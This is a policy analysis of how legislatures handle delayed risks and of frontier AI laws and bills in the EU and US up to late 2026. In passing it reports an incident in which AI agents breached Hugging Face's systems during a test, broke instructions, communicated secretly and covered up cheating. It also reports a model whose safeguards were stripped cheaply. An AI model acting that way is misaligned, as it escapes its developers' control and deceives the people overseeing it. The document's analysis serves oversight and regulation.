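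A deadline ten years away also gives its opponents ten years to fight it. In 2022 California adopted a rule requiring zero-emission cars to make up 35% of new sales in the 2026 model year and 100% in 2035, counting some plug-in hybrids. About a dozen states planned to follow it. The rule needed a federal waiver, which the EPA granted in December 2024. Congress cancelled the waiver six months later, using a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and California and ten other states sued. In Britain, ministers moved a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and a later government restored the 2030 date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the EU's 2035 target.

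Deadlines under the Clean Air Act had a similar history. Lehner recalls in *The Logjam* (2008) that the 1970 Act set national air-quality standards for the country to meet within a decade, and that Congress extended the deadlines in 1977 because the country was still far from meeting them. A distant deadline may still have an effect before it arrives, although each postponement makes the next one less believable. Carmakers had to plan new models years ahead, and some invested in electric cars partly because they expected the bans.

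Fagan and Levmore (2017), in *Legislative sunrises*, suggest that delaying a law's effect may also lead legislators to judge it more fairly, if they do not yet know who will benefit. Their example is an agreement to create new judgeships after the next presidential election. Congress tried almost exactly this in 2024. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in August to create 66 judgeships in stages, before anyone knew who would appoint the first judges. The House did not pass it until December, after Donald Trump had won, and President Biden vetoed it. The idea depends on both chambers passing the bill while the election outcome is still uncertain.

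Sunrise clauses suit harms that build slowly and industries that need time to replace equipment, but they are a poor choice for a danger that could arrive next year. A sunset clause makes more sense when the rule is probably wrong, losing it would be tolerable, and somebody powerful will press for renewal if it proves useful. A law can also combine the two, for example by introducing a duty in stages and letting only its technical details expire.

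### What the courts will allow

Gould and Van Loo want Congress to give agencies enough discretion to deal with dangers it did not foresee. Recent Supreme Court decisions make that harder. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That year it also held that people are entitled to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties against them for fraud. In its 2022 ruling on power stations, the Court had already required clear authority from Congress.

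Gould and Van Loo therefore advise Congress to delegate as precisely as it can. This advice conflicts with their hope of covering unforeseen dangers, because a precise statute becomes outdated more quickly. They suggest that Congress could instruct judges to resolve any ambiguity in the agency's favour, but the Court has not ruled on whether such a blanket instruction counts as clear authority. The approach Congress used for select agents may be safer. The statute sets the criteria, and an agency updates the list under them.

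Lazarus also proposed giving regulators long, staggered terms and limiting the president's power to dismiss them. Gould and Van Loo warn that the present Court may reject such protections. In 2025 it let the president remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their dismissals.

### Binding later majorities

A more basic objection is that today's legislators have no right to bind future ones. Lazarus calls this the "dead hand" concern and gives three replies. First, American law already makes many decisions hard to reverse, including through the structure of Congress. Second, his proposed restraints would make a climate law harder to weaken but easier to strengthen, which is meant to preserve later generations' choices. Third, failing to act also binds later generations, because they cannot undo damage to the climate by changing the law.

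The third reply is the most persuasive, but it assumes that today's legislators have correctly identified the danger. A Congress worried about government debt could use the same reasoning to make spending programmes hard to create. The reply is most convincing when the harm is irreversible and the evidence for it is good. Lazarus's restraints are fairly mild. One would require an independent analysis before Congress relaxed the law, but a later majority could repeal that requirement.

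Congress never enacted the comprehensive climate statute that Lazarus designed these restraints to protect, so the greater difficulty so far has been passing such a law. Lazarus (2024) wrote that the prospects for addressing climate change were far worse than he had hoped in 2009.

### Offices for the future

Some countries have created institutions to represent people who cannot yet vote. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under an Act that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review these bodies' work and make recommendations, which they may reject if they give reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019. But the first minister also cited the cost, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered. The Auditor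 General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act had made some difference but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its members, who are serving politicians, study long-term trends and respond to a report on the future that each government must produce. The committee rarely handles bills. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that members of parliament valued the committee's work but that its direct influence on policy was limited.

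An office could also examine what the government is failing to do. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, notes that the White House office that checks the costs and benefits of American regulations looks mainly at rules that agencies have already proposed. If an agency ignores a catastrophic risk, the office has no proposal to check. Livermore proposes that every agency identify the catastrophic risks within its remit and that a working group recommend new rules or laws within 300 days. The plan needs only a presidential order, so it would be easy to start, but the next president could easily stop it.

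Bodies with stronger powers have not always survived. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 that could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, which in practice could delay them. Parliament did not appoint a successor when the commissioner's term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with wide investigative powers, but reduced the post to a deputy's role in the general ombudsman's office in 2012. The Finnish committee, which cannot block anything, has lasted more than thirty years.

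## What legislatures have done about advanced AI

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had placed safety duties on the companies that build frontier AI, although no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe. The US Congress had passed no such law. The state laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report problems, and only the EU has given a regulator the power to take a dangerous model off the market.

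### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its popularity prompted negotiators to add rules for general-purpose models, though no disaster had occurred. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the binding rules but lets companies show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

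The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Since August 2025 these developers have had to test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, ordering companies to withdraw them, and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make sure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

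In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, but it left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

Because negotiators added those duties late, they used a definition of "serious incident" written for finished AI products. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the definition covers serious harm to property, but "property" appears to mean physical objects. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without the Act clearly requiring its developer to report it. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

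### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the law the state now has. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, among other duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

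Legislators also weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they changed the bill so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause harm, and they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025).

The narrower definition of an incident is probably the more serious loss. The law has four categories of incident, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that three of them require physical harm to have already happened. If a foreign state steals the data that makes up a model, the developer has to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard for the developer to judge. A reporting rule is the kind of cheap early measure that Collingridge recommends,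 but it does little to prevent harm if the reports come afterward.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that most of the changes brought it into line with California's law. The first version set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the new limits as $1 million and $3 million. Legislators also dropped a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law creates a state office to oversee large developers.

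Illinois then went further than either state with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Daily Herald reports that concerns from Anthropic and others led to clearer rules on who can be an auditor and how to protect company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

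| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Reporting and checking | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; Commission can evaluate models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
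| New York RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million | Incidents within 72 hours; state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Incident reports and a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits January 2028 |

A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of $300 million. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent in California than the fine.

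In both California and New York, the legislature passed a stricter AI bill than the governor would accept. Theories of legislative delay focus on legislators' own incentives, which seem a poor explanation here because the most important veto point was the governor's decision after the legislature had voted.

*California SB 53* (2025) also shows that legislators can act on a forecast. The California Legislature based the law partly on the experts' report and testimony about what models might soon be able to do. It also wrote that smaller developers might later pose significant catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be necessary. This is a sensible start, provided a later legislature follows up.

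### Bills that failed and a law that shrank

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed an AI bill calling for public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The president cannot veto a state law, but the letter was apparently enough to stop the bill. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. The result doesn't show that voters rewarded him for the bill, but proposing it did not end his career.

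Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department had sued over the original, and that Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. This post-enactment erosion was unusually fast, since the first version had not yet taken effect. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked for a veto.

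States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is about one in nine, compared with one in 155 for all measures in the current Congress. State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills on most subjects, and few of the 131 laws dealt with catastrophic risks. But the same companies lobby both Congress and the states, so industry pressure alone cannot explain the difference. Most states have no supermajority rule like the Senate's, and one party controls both the legislature and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois.

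### Whether Congress should override the states

Companies generally prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, and have sought one. House members put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws. Neither the order nor the FTC statement is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the privacy group EPIC has disputed the administration's authority each time.

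In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal law would have overridden the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal law.

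Safety groups objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on state lawmaking, which is a long time for a technology that changes every few months. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry and labour groups too.

The next version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dropped most of the draft's other subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The three state laws mainly cover these areas. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protections, though it creates a channel for anyone to report an incident.

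On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the bill's text by the end of the month.

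The same dispute helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s. State rules give companies a reason to want a federal law, mainly because it could replace those rules. Companies gain much less from supporting a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place. In the next Congress, either version would need at least four Republican votes under present Senate rules.

### Three ways to stop a model

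The three main federal proposals also differ on who should be able to stop a dangerous model and what they would have to show first. Two are bills before the House. The third is a private draft that Anthropic, which would be subject to it, has shared with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Main companies covered | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
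| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk above a set size |

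Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding. A company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day. The largest developers would have to let a licensed outside body assess their safety measures continuously, and that body would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

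Anthropic's draft has a similar duty to report within 72 hours but makes a model harder to block. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the risk exceeded $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A judge would also have to approve, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a president who wanted to punish one of them, but it would also take time and put the burden of proof on the government. A similar burden hampered the EPA for decades under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

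The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures for death and damage. Both bills give a figure for how severe the event must be but none for how likely. Suppose an evaluator finds a 1% chance that a new model will help someone kill 10,000 people within a year. The expected toll is 100 deaths, and the possible toll is 200 times the threshold. An official or judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance makes the risk "imminent" or "near-term", and could reasonably disagree with others about the answer.

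The two House bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through a Commerce Department order. The other bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security, so Congress would have to choose between the bills or rewrite both.

### A bill that may miss its own example

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had got into some of its internal systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible and the breach had begun during an internal test of their hacking ability. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). In their announcement, they cited the breach as an example of the risks they wanted to address.

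The posted draft of the "AI Kill Switch" bill is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was before either company disclosed the breach. The breach therefore brought attention to an existing bill, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, rather than prompting a new one in two days. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day as the kill switch bill, had also been in preparation for weeks.

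The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report a covered incident within 15 days. Some incidents would count before anyone was hurt, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut down. In this respect the bill is better than California's law. But the definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults.

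Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised two problems with the bill in late November, when it was still in committee. The breach began inside a structured test, so a company could argue that it would not have had to report it. The bill also defines the companies it covers by the systems they offer to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

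Lieu and Moran could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that an agent which reaches another company's systems has left that environment. That is reasonable, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company that wanted to avoid filing a report would read the bill differently. OpenAI had also released another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The bill might therefore apply, but a law with penalties of $2 million a day should make this clear.

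Some kind of exclusion makes sense because developers test models partly to make them misbehave, and requiring them to report every failed test would overwhelm the government with reports and discourage testing. Congress could instead exclude only behaviour that affects nothing outside the test. It would have to make that change itself, because the bill requires the Homeland Security Department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not the definition of an incident.

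Being able to shut a model down also helps only if someone knows it needs to be shut down. Ten members of the House said in a letter, reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents as well as reporting them.

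The other laws and bills would probably have had mixed results. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach but did not report a separate incident in May that also involved its agents. California's law would often not cover such an event because nobody was physically hurt, and the state has since ordered officials to propose a wider definition. The FRONTIER Act looks more suitable because its reportable incidents include loss of control and its exclusion for evaluations seems to apply only to deception.

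Drafting errors like this one support the view that technical complexity is an obstacle to legislating. The EU made a comparable mistake, although it had much more time and a large expert staff. In both cases, legislators described the kind of failure they expected, but a different kind occurred first.

### What Congress did after the warning

Ten House members from both parties called the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "warning shots" and asked in September for immediate legislation. That month, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Johnson instead cancelled a day of votes, and members left early to campaign. That week Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

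It is too early to conclude from this that Congress ignores near misses. Congress took eleven months to respond to Larry Wayne Harris's purchase of plague bacteria, and fewer than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. But unlike the anthrax letters, the Hugging Face breach caused no casualties, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. The breach therefore lacked most of the features that usually make the public demand action.

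### Voters and data centres

In an NBC News exit poll for the midterm elections on 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor (33%). This seems to contradict the idea that voters do not notice new technological risks.

The poll is weaker evidence than the total suggests. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that a Republican polling firm found only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Both results can be right, because a voter can have several major reasons but only one main one. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run it. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, treat the same figures as answers about data centres alone, and report that 76% of voters would oppose one in their community.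 Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

A data centre is like the wind turbines that Stokes studied in Ontario in that people can see it, it may raise their electricity bills, and they know which politicians approved it. None of this is true of a model that might one day help someone make a pathogen. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then neither of the main House bills on frontier AI had left committee.

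The elections therefore support the theory of traceability, but they also suggest that anger about a visible cost can draw attention to a less visible risk. In the Republican firm's poll, voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on. Legislators could respond to this anger with rules on catastrophic risk or only with limits on data centres.

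### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, has about $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that it spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Such spending could deter other politicians from sponsoring AI regulation, even if no one lobbies them.

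Supporters of regulation campaign too. Americans for Responsible Innovation bought advertisements in Trahan's home state against the June draft's preemption clause. After the election, more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders to keep industry allies from chairing important committees, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. These groups helped persuade legislators that preemption was unpopular, or at least made it harder to support. Their campaigning is contrary to Olson's theory, which predicts that the side with diffuse benefits will remain largely unorganised.

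The industry is also divided. Anthropic has drafted a bill to regulate itself and its rivals, while the trade group CCIA emphasises the cost of state rules. CCIA estimates that overriding those rules would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

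A company that asks for regulation may want to burden its competitors, as Romano suspected of large banks. That motive is less likely with the state AI laws, because their revenue thresholds spare smaller rivals from the heaviest duties. AI laws are clearly weaker because their costs fall on a few companies, but the industry cannot block them at will. Truthout criticises House Democratic leaders for putting members with heavy industry backing on the party's AI commission, yet one of the commission's five members is Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

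### Committees and the next Congress

AI bills in the House are split among several committees. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025 without a markup.

A select panel on AI could bring these subjects together, and as of October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled one out. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. These leaders are Democrats who could gain from leading on a popular issue, so their lobbying is good evidence that procedure and personal ambition can delay legislation even when a party wants it. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected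 Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold may be the greater obstacle, but no major bill on frontier AI has got far enough to need those votes. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. In the next Congress, he will join the House Democratic leadership, and his party will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats. If Trump vetoed an AI law, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

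At a conference in Washington on 1 December, state legislator Fiefia, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The lobbyist expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The privacy advocate did not expect a bill to become law within a year. Fiefia had no confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive law in that time and plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah.

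## Whether the lessons carry over to advanced AI

Congress may take another year or more to pass a law on frontier AI. Supporters of early legislation think that delay is dangerous because AI has the features that made legislatures slow to act on older risks, and it changes much faster. Opponents doubt that anyone understands the danger well enough to write a good law, and some think a bad law would do more harm than waiting.

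### The case for acting early

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm that nobody can undo.
2. The cost of rules falls on a few rich companies, which can organise against them.
3. The benefit is a disaster that does not happen, so voters cannot trace it to the legislators responsible.
4. People and companies come to depend on AI quickly, which makes later control more expensive.
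5. Legislatures will therefore tend to wait for visible harm, by which time it may be too late, so they should make a deliberate effort to act sooner.

Even if Congress is slow to act on AI, the delay may not do much damage. The amount depends on how reversible the harm is and how fast AI becomes entrenched.

Some releases of AI models cannot be reversed. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe an experiment at MIT in which researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave advice on recreating a pandemic virus, which it had refused to do before. The law professors admit that getting instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and no government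 can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A company can still shut down a model that runs only on its own computers.

There is good evidence that people quickly come to depend on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But AI researchers are an extreme case, and this kind of dependence makes it harder to withdraw AI, not harder to make the next model safer. A company can also usually replace one AI model with another far more easily than a country can replace its cars.

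Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate AI technology itself, starting during development, as well as its particular uses. A general-purpose model has uses that its developer never planned, and a review before release might catch a danger that no legislator had thought to name. But a company facing such an open-ended review would not know what it had to prove.

More recently, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together create a legal duty for states to act early to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They think nobody can rule out extinction, though they do not think it is likely. A duty that applied whenever a risk was above zero would cover many far-fetched dangers. Even if they are right about international law, no court can make Congress pass a statute.

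### Deciding without a reliable probability

In a July 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They described the estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They also argued that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

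In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replied that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also wrote that a majority of AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. He overstates this if he means the best-known survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, where the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question.

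Tokson thinks people can estimate the risk by dividing it into steps and looking for precedents for each. They would multiply the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then destroys us. For example, someone who estimates these at 50%, 40% and 25% gets a total risk of 5%. Someone who thinks each step is a fifth as likely gets 0.04%, a 125-fold difference. Dividing the risk into steps shows where people disagree, but it does not make the answer reliable.

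A legislature may not need a reliable estimate of the risk if the rule is cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of disaster by a tenth is worth having if that chance is above 0.1%. A halt to new frontier models that costs $200 billion a year and reduces the chance by nine-tenths is worth having only if the chance is above about 22%. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both accept the reporting rule and reject the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against drastic measures than against mild ones.

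People also disagree about what kind of risk AI is. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), two long-standing critics of environmental alarm doubt that AI systems will act on motives of their own, but accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with them. If they are right, money spent studying the goals of AI systems might do more good if spent on securing hospitals and power grids. The critics also accept that the agents in the Hugging Face breach broke instructions, communicated secretly and covered up cheating. A duty to detect and report such behaviour would help whether or not they are right about motives, because it applies regardless of what the software intended.

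### What could change in two years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold.

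| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from signing to first required audits | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| A three-year freeze on state law | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times |

The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A hundredfold increase would bring that to roughly 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, and a thousandfold increase to about 14 years.

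These figures extrapolate the trend, and there are several reasons not to treat them as a forecast. Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the earlier doubling time. At that rate, the increase would be 64-fold after two years and about 500-fold after three.

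The measurements are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for one model was 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold difference equal to more than a year of progress at the latest rate. METR has since added longer tasks, partly to deal with this. METR (2026) also notes that timing the human testers differently could change the result by more than a quarter. Such an error matters less because, if it stays constant, it does not affect the doubling time.

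A more serious problem is that a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

Ordinary work is messier too. OpenAI estimated that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. But OpenAI's agents were improving fast. In March they completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. So the length of task they could complete at least 23% of the time had at least doubled in seven months. A doubling every seven months would still mean an elevenfold increase in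 two years.

Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. That rate matters for a business that needs reliable work, but less for an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

The trend could also speed up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years on certain tasks, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. However, a model that can work a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous.

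Even an elevenfold change, rather than a hundredfold one, would make it hard for a legislature in 2026 to judge what a 2028 model could do. But it would also make a detailed statute passed in 2026 outdated by 2028. Speed is therefore a better argument for giving an agency the power to update rules than for writing detailed rules early.

### Kyoto, resilience and mistaken rules

In *Rules for Robots* (2023), the economist James Broughel compares the debate about advanced AI with the climate debate of the 1990s, when the United States was considering the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit rich countries' emissions. He asks whether the danger is real, how bad it would be, and whether policy could prevent it at a reasonable cost. He then compares prevention (rules imposed in advance) with resilience (relying on markets to make society richer and better able to cope).

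Broughel combines the possible answers into eight scenarios. Resilience is better in four and prevention is never clearly better, so he makes resilience the default. But in each of those four, human-level AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy could achieve what people want, so prevention could not have been better in any of them. His table does not show which approach is better in the other four, which are the ones legislators argue about.

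Kyoto is not a reassuring precedent either. Broughel says the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining, but the target was 7% below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012, and the EPA's inventory put 2012 emissions about 5% above the 1990 level. He also compares today's uncertainty about AI with a scientific question about climate change that was later settled in favour of the people who had given the warnings.

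Broughel is more persuasive on the harm precaution can do. He cites estimates that regulation delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by up to ten years. Badly designed AI rules could similarly delay medical research. He also accepts strict rules when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. The state laws on frontier AI partly address that danger, so he is closer to their supporters than his default position suggests.

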